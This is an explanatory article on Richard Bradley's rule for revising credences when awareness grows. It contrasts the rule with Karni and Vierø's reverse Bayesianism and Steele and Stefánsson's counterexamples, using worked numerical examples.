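# Bradley's rigid extension rule for updating when awareness grows

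## Why standard Bayesian updating is silent about new possibilities

Bayesian epistemology studies how a reasonable person's degrees of belief should fit together and change over time. Its main rule of change, conditionalisation, applies when a person learns that something she had already thought of is true. It does not cover what philosophers call awareness growth, in which a person thinks of something new, such as an explanation she had overlooked or an option she had not listed. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), Richard Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed a rule for awareness growth. Under this rule, the person's new degrees of belief, conditional on the old possibilities, should equal her old ones, and she should assign degrees of belief to the new possibilities in a way that preserves this match.

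### Credences and conditionalisation

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured by a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The set of propositions an agent has credences in is her algebra. The algebra is closed under "not", "and" and "or", so an agent with credences in "it will rain" and "it will be windy" also has credences in "it will not rain", "it will rain and be windy" and "it will rain or be windy". Bayesians hold that a rational agent's credence function, P, obeys the laws of probability. A tautology gets 1, a contradiction gets 0, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences.

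Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, has a homely example. A woman thinks it about equally likely that there are pears in her fridge and that there are not, and she thinks that if there are pears, her roommate has probably been shopping. These credences fit the story:

| | Roommate shopped | Roommate did not shop |
|---|---|---|
| Pears in the fridge | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No pears in the fridge | 0.1 | 0.4 |

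Her credence that the roommate shopped is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Conditional credence is defined as P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero, so her credence that the roommate shopped, given that there are pears, is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Now she opens the fridge and sees pears. Under conditionalisation, her new credence in any proposition B should equal her old credence in B given what she has learned. So her credence that the roommate shopped goes from 0.5 to 0.8. In the table, she strikes out the bottom row and scales up the top row until it sums to 1.

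In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson split this rule into two conditions that are together equivalent to it. Q is the agent's credence function after she learns A.

- Certainty: Q(A) = 1.
- Rigidity: Q(B given A) = P(B given A), for every B in the algebra.

To check the equivalence, first suppose both conditions hold. Since Q(A) = 1, no credence is left for cases in which A is false, so Q(B) = Q(B given A). By rigidity, this equals P(B given A), which is conditionalisation. Conversely, suppose Q(B) = P(B given A) for every B. Taking B to be A gives Q(A) = P(A given A) = 1, which is the first condition. Rigidity follows because Q(B given A) is Q(A and B) divided by Q(A), which equals P(A and B given A), and therefore P(B given A).

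In the fridge case, certainty is the rise in her credence in pears from 0.5 to 1. Her credences conditional on there being pears stay the same, which is rigidity. For example, she already had a credence of 0.8 that her roommate had shopped given that there were pears, and looking in the fridge gave her no reason to revise it.

In 1965, Richard Jeffrey showed how to drop certainty and keep rigidity. Suppose the kitchen is dark and the woman only glimpses something pear-shaped, so her credence that there are pears rises to 0.9. Her conditional credences that the roommate shopped stay at 0.8 given pears and 0.2 given no pears, so her new credence that the roommate shopped is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Rigidity therefore applies more widely than certainty, and it is the condition that Bradley carries over to awareness growth.

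### A new possibility has no prior credence

In Aronowitz's continuation of the story, the pears have leaves on them and no stickers, and it occurs to the woman that they might have come from a farm. Perhaps her friend Nina, who grows pears, has paid a surprise visit. What should her credence be that Nina visited?

Conditionalisation gives no answer here. It would set the new credence at P(Nina visited and there are pears) / P(there are pears), but the numerator is undefined because the algebra contained no proposition about Nina. Conditionalising also works by removing the cells of the table that have been ruled out and rescaling the rest. The woman has ruled nothing out, and she needs to add a cell for the possibility that Nina visited.

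Saying that the missing proposition had a credence of zero all along makes the problem worse, because an agent certain that her list of possibilities was complete could then never revise it by conditionalising. The zero would follow from the four cells' credences summing to 1, which leaves nothing for any other possibility if she takes the cells to be exhaustive. Let N be the neglected possibility and E any evidence with a credence above zero. P(N given E) is P(N and E) / P(E), and P(N and E) can be no larger than P(N), which is zero. So N stays at zero whatever the agent learns.

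*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn 2015) shows how badly this can go with the example of a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if it does and a 20% chance if it does not, and she gives the two possibilities equal credence. She tests five dishes with strips she assumes are perfectly reliable, and all five test positive. The probability of this result is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion, if the restaurant takes the precautions, and 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.00032, if it does not. After conditionalising, her credence that the restaurant does not take the precautions is more than three million times her credence that it does.

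But five positives out of five would be very unlikely in either kitchen, so a sensible inspector would start to suspect her strips. Contaminated strips would all read positive whatever was in the food. That hypothesis fits the data perfectly, but on the standard model its credence is zero and stays there. Further testing doesn't help, because each additional positive result multiplies the odds in favour of the careless kitchen by another twenty. The problem is entirely that the hypothesis was missing from her list before testing began. Had she given contaminated strips a one in a thousand chance at the outset, and split the rest evenly between the other two hypotheses, the same five results would have raised that chance to about 0.86.

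A defender of the standard theory can reply that an ideally rational agent would already have had every possibility on the list. The philosopher of science Clark Glymour considered this reply in 1980. Aronowitz quotes his wording of it, "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory", and his objection that Bayesians want their theory to explain scientific argument, which involves new theories even when it is ideal. The objection seems right, since much of science involves new ideas.

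Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) helped found Bayesian decision theory, also did not expect anyone to plan for the whole world at once. He thought people cut their problems down to "small worlds" and reason within those, and he admitted that he could not state criteria for choosing them. Conditionalisation works well inside a small world. The woman at the fridge has just found that hers was too small, and the theory has no rule for moving to a bigger one.

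Philosophers of science call this difficulty the problem of new theories. Glymour raised it alongside the problem of old evidence. Once an agent is certain of E, her credence in a theory given E equals her credence in the theory, so E can no longer support the theory. Yet scientists often support a new theory with facts that everyone already knew. The inspector faces both problems, since her five results were in before she thought of the strips. Wenmackers and Romeijn argue that the problem of new theories has to come first, because a theory must be in the algebra before anyone can ask what supports it.

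In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman considered handling the problem by limiting Bayesianism to what Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the routine research between revolutions. According to Aronowitz, Earman objected that if every reshuffling of credences to make room for a new theory counts as a revolution, revolutions happen all the time and there is almost nothing left for Bayesianism to cover. Economists studied the subject separately, calling it unawareness, and focused on decisions. Their agents can discover new actions as well as new facts about the world.

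Standard Bayesian theory has no rule for responding to new possibilities, which might suggest that rationality requires little here. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, argues that rationality constrains the response to awareness growth considerably less than the response to new evidence. Bradley thinks that a fairly strong constraint still applies.

### Refinement and expansion

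Awareness can grow in two ways. Bradley gives an example of each, and *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) sets both out in full. An agent is thinking about tomorrow's weather, which might be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either hot or cold. She has a credence in each of the eight resulting prospects (Bradley's word for ways the world might be). Suppose her credence is 0.4 in cold and rainy, 0.2 in cold and cloudy, and 0.1 in cold and snowy, with the remaining 0.3 spread over the other five.

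Then she realizes that the day might be humid or not humid. Each of the eight prospects splits in two, giving her sixteen. This kind of awareness growth, which divides old possibilities into finer ones, is called refinement. Her old list was too coarse, but it was complete, because any day, humid or not, already fell under one of its prospects.

Suppose instead that she starts again from the original eight prospects and realises that it might be misty, where mist is incompatible with cloud, rain, snow and sun. She adds "misty and hot" and "misty and cold", which gives her ten prospects. Awareness growth that adds possibilities incompatible with all the old ones is called expansion. Her old list was incomplete, although she had treated it as complete.

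After the refinement, her credences in the original eight prospects still sum to 1, so the laws of probability don't require her to change them. She does have to decide how much of the 0.2 for a cold and cloudy day goes to a humid one. After the expansion, she must lower some of the original eight credences if she is to give any credence to mist, because they already sum to 1. The laws of probability require the ten new credences to sum to 1, but they don't determine which of the original ones she should lower, so she could take all of the credence for mist from snow.

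Real cases are often messier than pure refinement or pure expansion. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, someone guessing what film the local cinema will show has considered only whether it will be in French or German and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. Realising that the language might be hard or easy to follow would be a refinement, realising that the film might be a drama would be an expansion, and she could realise both at once. A refinement can also be partial. If only French could be hard or easy to follow, only the French possibilities would be subdivided. Aronowitz traces the distinction between refinement and expansion back at least to Earman and notes that philosophers usually treat it as a matter of degree.

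### Bradley's theory for limited agents

In the *Introduction*, Bradley (2017) calls Bayesian decision theory essentially correct for certain idealised problems in which people are "unbounded". Their attitudes are consistent, they believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, and they have a settled opinion on everything relevant. Real people are not like this, so many real decisions fall outside the theory.

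*Decision Theory with a Human Face* offers what Bradley (2015), in a draft of the book, calls "a normative theory of rationality for the bounded", meaning an account of how people should reason given that their time, skill and imagination are limited. Economists and psychologists, by contrast, have long studied how such people in fact decide. Bradley writes in the draft that rationality surely does not require anyone to be aware of all possibilities. It does require consistency, and he intends his principles to specify which patterns of belief are permissible without prescribing what to believe.

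*Changing Your Mind* (Bradley 2017, ch. 12) treats awareness growth, in which people extend their attitudes to new prospects, as one of several ways to change one's mind. People also revise opinions, form opinions where they had none, and lose prospects by forgetting. They retreat from an opinion when the evidence behind it turns out to be unreliable, and suspend judgement when, say, two experts disagree. Classical Bayesian models are completely adequate only for revision. The main obstacle to modelling the rest is the assumption that agents have an opinion about everything from the start, which leaves no room for making up one's mind for the first time.

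What exactly counts as being unaware of something? The book defines it as a situation in which judgements about certain possibilities are not available to the agent when she deliberates. Mahtani objected that a person can have an attitude to a possibility that is not before her mind at the moment. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, conceded the point and proposed a model with four layers, running outwards from the centre of attention:

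1. Prospects to which the agent is attending. Bradley, as he writes, is attending to the question of what rationality requires.
2. Prospects to which she has an attitude but is not attending. He believes that there is milk in his fridge, though he was not thinking about it until he needed an example.
3. Prospects that she is aware of, in the sense that she could form an opinion about them with a little effort, but to which she has no attitude yet. Whether most residents of Kathmandu keep milk in their fridges is one of his.
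4. Prospects of which she is strictly unaware, because she cannot at present conceive of them. He cannot give an example of his own, for obvious reasons, so he borrows one from other people: the ancient Egyptians had no opinion about which smartphone has the longest battery life, and could not have formed one.

Bradley allows that "unawareness" may be the right word only for possibilities that stay out of reach without outside intervention, and that the rest may be better described as inattention. By that standard his own weather example is mild, since anybody who can think about rain can think about mist, and most adults have some idea of how common mist is where they live. For such a person mist probably belongs in the second layer, or at the furthest in the third, and when she thinks of it she may also recall a good deal of background knowledge. Bradley agrees with Mahtani that much of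 the literature relies on cases like this. He still prefers to begin with cases in which the agent becomes aware of a possibility and learns nothing else about it, so that any change in her credences comes from the new possibility itself and not from new information or inference.

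## Bradley's rule and Karni and Vierø's reverse Bayesianism

Bradley's rule links an agent's credences before her awareness grows, P, to her credences afterwards, P+. The link runs through the old domain, D, which is the proposition that one of the possibilities she had already considered obtains. For someone who has just thought of mist, D is the proposition that tomorrow will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny. The rule is:

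P+(A given D) = P(A), for every proposition A in the old algebra.

So if she supposes that one of the old possibilities is true, her credences should be what they were before she thought of the new one.

Bradley states the rule in words in his chapter on changing one's mind, in a passage that Steele and Stefánsson quote. They write a formula of this kind and call it Awareness Rigidity. In his 2022 reply to critics, Bradley uses "reverse Bayesianism", the name that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø coined for their own rule. "Rigid extension" is a plain description of what the agent does, which is to extend her credences to a larger algebra and keep those conditional on D rigid.

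### The two cases

P+(A given D) is P+(A and D) / P+(D), so multiplying both sides of the rule by P+(D) gives P+(A and D) = P+(D) × P(A). Both cases follow from this equation.

In a refinement, the agent is certain that one of the old possibilities obtains, so P+(D) = 1 and the equation reduces to P+(A) = P(A), which leaves all her old credences unchanged. Her credence in a cold and cloudy day stays at 0.2 after she thinks of humidity, and the rule lets her divide that 0.2 between humid and dry days in any way.

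In an expansion, D is no longer certain, because the new possibilities lie outside it. An old prospect A, such as a cold and rainy day, can be true only if D is, so "A and D" is just A, and P+(A) = P+(D) × P(A). Her credence in every old prospect is therefore multiplied by the same factor, P+(D), which is 0.8 if she gives mist a credence of 0.2.

| | At first | After she thinks of humidity | After she thinks of mist instead |
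|---|---|---|---|
| Cold and rainy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Cold and cloudy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Cold and snowy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| The other five old prospects | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Misty, hot or cold | not considered | not considered | 0.2 |

Under Bradley's rule, cold rain remains four times as probable as cold snow, so she can't take mist's share entirely out of snow. Conversely, keeping the ratios between old prospects implies Bradley's rule. To keep them, she must multiply all the old credences by the same factor. Those credences used to sum to 1 and now sum to P+(D), so the factor must be P+(D).

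Not every pair of old propositions can keep its ratio, however. Let A be "cold and rainy". Her credences in A and not-A were 0.4 and 0.6, but after she thinks of mist they are 0.32 and 0.68, because not-A now includes the misty days. Had she kept the ratio at two to three, A would have stayed at 0.4, since the two credences must sum to 1. The same would be true of each of the other prospects, leaving nothing for mist. Steele and Stefánsson therefore limit the ratio rule to "basic" propositions, which do not contain "not", "and" or "or". Bradley's formula needs no such limit, because conditioning on D removes the misty days from not-A. That leaves 0.32 for A and 0.48 for not-A, the original ratio of two to three.

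The two versions can also disagree about broader propositions. Suppose 0.1 of the remaining 0.3 was on a cold and sunny day, so that her credence in a cold day was 0.8 and in a hot one 0.2. Under Bradley's rule, she keeps this four-to-one ratio conditional on D, but she need not keep it overall. If she thinks misty days are always cold, her credence in a cold day becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.84. If she thinks they are always hot, it becomes 0.64. This seems sensible, since the new kind of weather may well be colder or hotter than the old kinds. But "cold" and "hot" are incompatible basic propositions, so the ratio rule as Steele and Stefánsson state it would keep their ratio at four to one, which makes it a stronger requirement than Bradley's formula for expansions.

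### Bradley's argument from conservatism

Why should the old ratios survive at all? Bradley argues from a horse race. You believe that only two horses, Speedy and Steady, can run, and you have put a good deal of work into estimating each one's chances. At the last minute you hear that there is a third horse, about which you know nothing. He applies three principles:

1. Success: your new set of possibilities should include the third horse running and winning.
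2. Consistency: your new credences should be consistent.
3. Conservatism: you should not revise any aspect of your credences that what you have learned gives you no reason to revise.

Suppose your credences were 0.6 for Speedy and 0.4 for Steady, and you decide to give the newcomer 0.25. Success and consistency allow any division of the remaining 0.75. The argument for keeping the old ratio relies mainly on conservatism, together with the premise that merely learning of a new possibility does not change the balance of reasons for and against the old ones. Your research favoured Speedy over Steady by three to two, and the arrival of an unknown horse does not discredit it. So the new credences should be 0.45 for Speedy, 0.30 for Steady and 0.25 for the newcomer. Bradley makes an exception for horses whose performance depends on how many are running, because you have then acquired new information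 as well as new awareness, and he would model both.

Conservatism alone does not determine which aspect of your credences to conserve. You can't keep all your credences the same and still give the third horse a chance. It would also be conservative, in a way, to keep the difference between your credences in the first two horses instead of their ratio. You could do this by taking 0.125 from each, which gives 0.475 and 0.275.

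A bet shows the problem with keeping the difference. Suppose a bookmaker offers a ticket that pays £1 if Speedy wins and refunds your money if the third horse does. Before you heard about the third horse, a fair price was 60p. If you keep the ratio, it is still 60p, because 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. If you keep the difference, the price rises to about 63p, although you have learned nothing that bears on Speedy against Steady. Keeping the ratio also has the advantage that if the third horse pulls out, ordinary conditionalisation takes you back to 0.6 and 0.4.

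The premise about reasons is therefore the weak point, and Steele and Stefánsson give examples in which a new possibility does seem to favour one old possibility over another. Before she can apply the rule, the agent also needs an embedding, which maps each old proposition to the new one that stands for it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, treats this as a separate, earlier stage.

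Bradley intends the principle to cover preferences as well as beliefs. In a passage that Mahtani quotes, he says that in an expansion the agent should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences". If she prefers cold rain to cold snow, becoming aware of mist should not reverse that preference, and she then has to decide where mist belongs in the ranking.

The rule does not determine how much credence to give a new possibility. The 0.2 for mist was a stipulation, and 0.01 or 0.99 would also have satisfied the formula. After the expansion, two of the agent's ten credences are free, one for misty and hot days and one for misty and cold days. After the refinement, she has eight free choices, one for each old prospect she has to divide.

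### Karni and Vierø's model

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, arrived at nearly the same rule from the economic theory of choice, using a model they first presented in a working paper of the same title (Karni and Vierø 2010). They start with the acts a person can choose and the consequences she thinks acts can have, and build the possible states from these. Each state is a function from acts to consequences, which specifies what each act would lead to.

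An investor can put her money into one of two companies. As far as she knows, an investment either doubles her money or returns it unchanged. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states.

| | Both double | Only the first doubles | Only the second doubles | Neither doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in the first company | doubled | doubled | unchanged | unchanged |
| Invest in the second company | doubled | unchanged | doubled | unchanged |
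| Her credence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The number of states is the number of consequences raised to the power of the number of acts. If it occurs to her that a company might go bankrupt and lose her money, she has three consequences and 3² = 9 states. Five new states join the original four, so this is an expansion. If she instead hears of a third company, she has three acts and 2³ = 8 states. Each original state splits in two, depending on whether the third company would double her money, so this is a refinement.

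Karni and Vierø also consider a third kind of discovery, in which the acts and consequences are familiar but the link between them is new. When the French were trying to build the Panama Canal, their doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. Everybody knew about bowls of water and yellow fever, but nobody thought the one could lead to the other. In the model, the states containing such a link were already included, with a credence of zero. Raising their credence above zero is therefore not awareness growth in the strict sense, but conditionalisation can't do it either.

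The investor has preferences between the two companies and also among imaginary bets on the states, and the prizes of these bets can be lotteries. Karni and Vierø assume that she maximises expected utility at every level of awareness. They add axioms that connect her preferences before and after a discovery.

- Invariant risk preferences: she ranks lotteries over the old consequences in the same way before and after.
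- Awareness consistency, for new consequences: if two bets have the same result in every new state, she ranks them as she did before the discovery.
- Projection consistency, for new acts: she ranks bets on the old states in the same way as the matching bets on the groups of finer states that have replaced them.

A variant of awareness consistency covers new links. The axiom resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should not depend on the cases where they have the same outcome. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (2021) that the first axiom is redundant, since Dominiak and Tserenjigmid showed in 2018 that it follows from the other axioms and expected utility theory.

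Preferences between bets can fix ratios of credences. Suppose one bet doubles the investor's stake if only the second company doubles, and another gives her a two-in-three chance of doubling it if only the first does. Otherwise both return her stake. Her credence is 0.2 that only the second company doubles and 0.3 that only the first does, so each bet gives her a 0.2 chance of doubling her stake and she is indifferent between them. Now she thinks of bankruptcy. Both bets return her stake in all five new states, so by awareness consistency she must still be indifferent. Her credence that only the second company doubles must therefore still be two-thirds of her credence that only the first does.

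The general proof for new consequences works the same way. When two bets agree on the new states, the terms for those states cancel, so her preference between the bets depends only on the old states. She ranks the bets using P before the discovery and P+ after it, and the axiom requires the two rankings to match for every such pair. Under expected utility theory, only one probability function fits a full set of these rankings. So P+, rescaled to sum to 1 over the old states, must be P. If s is any old state and D is the set of all old states, Karni and Vierø's equation is P+(s) / P+(D) = P(s), which is Bradley's rule.

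Their theorem has a counterpart for new acts, where a group of finer states replaces each old state. The ratios between the groups' credences are the same as those between the old states' credences. The groups exhaust the new space, so their credences sum to 1 and each group has exactly the credence of the state it replaced, as in Bradley's treatment of refinement. The converses of both theorems also hold, so an expected utility maximiser satisfies the axioms if she keeps her utilities for old consequences and preserves the ratios of credences in this way.

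Reverse Bayesianism gets its name from the direction of the change. Chakravarty and colleagues explain that conditionalising the new credences on the old states gives back the old credences. Ordinary learning moves the agent from a larger space to a smaller one, and growing awareness reverses that move.

### How the two accounts differ

Bradley describes the two proposals as very similar in spirit but developed in different frameworks. He uses an algebra of propositions, any of which can be new. In Karni and Vierø's model, possibilities become finer only when the agent discovers an act. Humidity as such has no place in the model, though it could enter indirectly if she thought of hanging out the washing. But their model makes clear how the old and new spaces correspond, because the agent can tell from each new state what the old acts would lead to. Karni and Vierø can also handle new links,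 which begin with a credence of zero. Bradley's conditional formula can't raise the credence of a proposition that the agent had already considered and rejected, because if P(A) is zero, then P+(A given D) is zero too.

Steele and Stefánsson grant that the ratio rule may be defensible in Karni and Vierø's restricted setting, where the new states added by an expansion are by construction incompatible with the old ones. They object to treating the rule as a general requirement of rationality, which is closer to what Bradley wants the rule to be.

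Bradley also justifies the rule differently, arguing that you should not change your mind about Speedy and Steady without a reason. Karni and Vierø instead appeal to preferences, and their theorem shows exactly which patterns of choice go with the rule. Anyone who accepts expected utility theory before and after a new consequence is discovered, but rejects the fixed ratios, has to reject awareness consistency. This doesn't add much to the case for the rule, however, because awareness consistency is already very close to the conclusion, stated in terms of bets. Someone who thinks that bankruptcy gives her reason to reconsider the first company's prospects will not accept it. She would need a reason to hold her preferences fixed, and Bradley's conservatism is an attempt to give one.

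Both accounts leave open what credences an agent should give to new possibilities. Karni and Vierø deny that this is a serious limitation, because ordinary Bayesianism does not determine an agent's prior credences either. They say that in their theory, as in ordinary Bayesianism, one can recover the missing credences from the agent's preferences. The comparison is only partly fair, because an ordinary Bayesian picks her priors once and conditionalisation then determines her later credences, while an agent whose awareness grows has to make a new choice with every discovery.

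### Extensions and tests

Chakravarty and colleagues narrow that choice by assuming act independence, which means that the outcome of one act is statistically independent of the outcomes of the others. Suppose the investor hears of a third company and gives it a 0.3 chance of doubling her money. Under act independence, she splits every old state in the same proportion, so "both double", which had probability 0.3, becomes one state with probability 0.09 in which the third company also doubles her money and another with probability 0.21 in which it doesn't. Her estimate for the third company therefore determines how she splits all four old states, whereas reverse Bayesianism alone would have let her choose each split separately.

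She needs two new credences, one for each company going bankrupt. Suppose these are 0.1 for the first company and 0.2 for the second. The chance that neither goes bankrupt is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so she multiplies each of her four old credences by 0.72. The other 0.28 goes to the new states, with 0.08 for those where only the first company goes bankrupt, 0.18 for those where only the second does, and 0.02 for the one where both do. She divides the 0.08 and the 0.18 according to her old credences about the surviving company.

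Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the investor learns the 0.1 and the 0.2 when she makes the discovery, which leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. The independence assumption is also often false. They think it plausible for groundwater contamination from fracking and fires from imported gas, but not for catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, since both risks depend on how common the virus is. Two companies in the same economy look more like the second case, so the investor would also need to know how strongly the risks are correlated.

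Karni and Vierø later relaxed their original assumptions by extending the model to people who have probabilistic beliefs but do not maximise expected utility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow the discovery of a new consequence to rule out states that the agent had thought possible. The original theorem has to exclude this, because a state whose credence falls to zero can't keep its ratio to the states that remain possible.

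It is unclear how far the theory can be tested by observing people's choices. Chakravarty and colleagues cite a 2018 criticism by Chambers and Hayashi, who showed that after a person discovers a new consequence, the model makes no definite prediction about choices among the acts actually open to her. The investor, for example, should at first prefer the first company, which has a 0.6 chance of doubling her money, compared with 0.5 for the second. Once she has thought of bankruptcy, either choice fits the model, since she may believe that either company is likely to fail. An experimenter could avoid this problem by offering bets on the old states, for which the model does have definite implications.

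Chakravarty and colleagues describe the laboratory results in a 2021 working paper by Becker and colleagues as consistent with reverse Bayesianism. The results support Karni and Vierø's theory as a prediction of behaviour, but they have less bearing on Bradley's claim, which is about how people ought to revise their credences.

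## Steele and Stefánsson's case against a general rule

Katie Steele of the Australian National University and Orri Stefánsson of Stockholm University reject Bradley's premise that merely learning of a new possibility leaves the balance of reasons between the old ones unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson argue in three steps:

1. A person can become aware of a proposition that she takes to be evidence for one old proposition over another.
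2. When she has such evidence, she may rationally change the ratio of her credences in the two.
3. Reverse Bayesianism forbids the change, so she can violate it without being irrational.

The step from the first premise to the second is difficult. Evidence ordinarily changes a person's credences when they learn that it is true, and someone who has just thought of a possibility has not learned that. The examples therefore have to show that thinking of a possibility can be enough by itself to change credences.

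### Relativity, the surprise party and the film

Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light would always be 300,000 kilometres per second or would depend on the observer's speed. They had not thought of special relativity. When Einstein proposed it, they considered it relevant to that question, and their relative confidence in the two answers changed. Steele and Stefánsson have the physicists accept the theory as well as become aware of it. Acceptance is a further change of belief, so the example does not isolate the effect of becoming aware of the theory.

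The second example avoids that problem. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had told you she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends or acquaintances. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You become less confident that they are having an affair, relative to your confidence that they are just warm friends.

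A numerical example shows which rules this breaks. Suppose you had thought of two reasons for the visit, a romantic meeting and a social call. You now give a credence of 0.5 to a third, the party, which excludes the other two.

| | Romantic meeting | Social call | Planning a party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affair, before | 0.70 | 0.10 | not considered | 0.80 |
| Warm friends, before | 0 | 0.10 | not considered | 0.10 |
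| Acquaintances, before | 0 | 0.10 | not considered | 0.10 |
| Affair, after | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Warm friends, after | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Acquaintances, after | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

An affair used to be eight times as probable as warm friendship, and now they are equally probable. This change violates reverse Bayesianism as Steele and Stefánsson state it, but not Bradley's rule. The old domain D is the proposition that the visit was a romantic meeting or a social call, and its new credence is 0.5. Given D, the credence in an affair is still 0.40 / 0.5 = 0.8 and the credence in warm friendship is still 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, so the change in their ratio comes entirely from the party column.

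This result depends on your having thought about reasons for the visit. Suppose you had only asked whether the two were lovers, friends or acquaintances. Those three possibilities would have been exhaustive, and the party, which is compatible with each, would have split each of them. The case would then be a refinement, and Bradley's rule would keep the probability of the affair at 0.8. So whether the example counts against the rule depends on a detail that Steele and Stefánsson do not specify.

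The film example is a refinement under any description, and it is the more serious problem for Bradley. The person guessing what the cinema will show gives a thriller and a comedy credence 0.5 each. She then realises that the film's language might be easy or hard. She knows the owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. Suppose, again for illustration, that her credence in easy language is 0.8, and her credence in a thriller is 0.7 given easy language and 0.3 given hard. Her credence in a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

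Every film she had considered has either easy or hard language, so D is certain, and both Bradley's rule and reverse Bayesianism require her credence that the film is a thriller to stay at 0.5. To obey while keeping her conditional credences of 0.7 and 0.3, she would have to lower her credence in easy language from 0.8 to 0.5, ignoring what she knows about the owner. Or she could keep the 0.8 and lower her credence in a thriller given easy language, for example to 0.55. Neither change seems rationally required.

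One could object that she should have expected a simple film, and hence a thriller, all along, and is only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she had never considered language as a way for a film to be simple. She had most of what she needed for the inference, and the new thought supplied the rest. In their 2021 book they add, crediting the philosopher Alan Hájek, that if her earlier credences were flawed, it is unclear why she should be conservative about them.

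### Awareness Rigidity

Reverse Bayesianism may be a clumsy statement of a better principle. Steele and Stefánsson look for one by asking what the agent should hold fixed. Of the propositions that covered every possibility in the old space, they pick the one that covers the fewest possibilities in the new space and call it T*. When the cinema-goer thinks of dramas, "French or German" still covers everything but "thriller or comedy" no longer does, so the latter is T*. Awareness Rigidity then requires that P+(A given T*) = P(A) for every old proposition A.

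T* has the same role as Bradley's D. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson say that this is the norm Bradley calls "rigid extension", apart from subtle differences about the background algebra. They deny that any part of the algebra stays constant when awareness grows.

Steele and Stefánsson find Awareness Rigidity plausible for the relativity case. The physicists' credences about light given Newton's theory can stay the same, while the possibility of Einstein's theory changes their overall credences. In a full refinement like the film case, however, T* covers the whole new space, so the principle again requires every old credence to stay the same. Since Steele and Stefánsson think the cinema-goer may move to 0.62, they reject the principle as a general requirement.

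They also offer an explanation of the example. In their model, a possibility is an assignment of "true" or "false" to each basic proposition the agent is aware of. Adding "easy" and "hard" replaces all the old possibilities with longer ones, so "thriller" corresponds to an entirely new set of possibilities. They conclude that there is no clear line between the credences that awareness growth affects and those it leaves alone. This argument is less convincing than the example itself. The same replacement happens when someone thinking about tomorrow's weather thinks of humidity, but that gives her no obvious reason to change her credence in cold rain.

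For expansion, Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational agent can ever violate Awareness Rigidity. A variant of Bradley's horse race might be such a case. Suppose your credence that Speedy will win is 0.6 because of a tip from someone who claimed to have considered every horse that could run. When a third horse occurs to you, you might trust the tip less and lower your credence in Speedy, even on the supposition that one of the first two horses wins. Bradley could answer that you have also learned something about the tipster, and that this changes the ratio between your credences in the first two horses.

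### Evidentially irrelevant growth

The fallback in the original article is modest. Reverse Bayesianism describes the cases in which the new propositions are evidentially irrelevant to the comparison between two old ones. *Beyond Uncertainty* makes this precise for pure expansions and pure refinements. Let N be the proposition that at least one of the newly considered basic propositions is true. Awareness growth is evidentially irrelevant to A versus B if one of two conditions holds:

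- P+(A given N) and P+(B given N) are both zero.
- P+(A given N) / P+(B given N) = P(A) / P(B).

If the growth is irrelevant in this sense, and Awareness Rigidity holds for A and B in particular, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. In an expansion, P+(A) is the sum of P+(D) × P(A) and P+(N) × P+(A given N). If each of these terms is four times the corresponding term for B, then P+(A) is four times P+(B).

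In the weather example, cold rain and cold snow are both impossible on a misty day, so adding misty days doesn't change their ratio. The ratio of cold days to hot days stays at four to one only if misty days also divide four to one. In the party case, an affair was eight times as probable as warm friendship before the suggestion of a party, but given a party it is only one-eighth as probable, so the suggestion is plainly relevant to their relative probability.

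The definition doesn't help the cinema-goer find out whether the ratio should change. Every film's language is either easy or hard, so N is certain, and the second condition only restates that the ratio has not changed. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that their restricted principle is a matter of logic and not a substantive norm. They added the rigidity condition after Mahtani found counterexamples to an earlier draft.

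Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general conservative rule for awareness growth. But conditionalisation may have similar limits. They cite the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, who held in 1982 that conditionalisation applies if and only if one judges that rigidity would hold. Bradley's conservatism also allows changes made for a new reason, so he could accept that probability ratios sometimes change, as long as something other than the growth in awareness changes them.

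### Bradley's two-step reply

This is roughly how Bradley replies. He grants that a new possibility can prompt enquiry or inference that eventually changes the old ratios, as the examples show. But he wants to model that "separately, downstream from the initial response to the growth in awareness", and his rule governs only that initial response.

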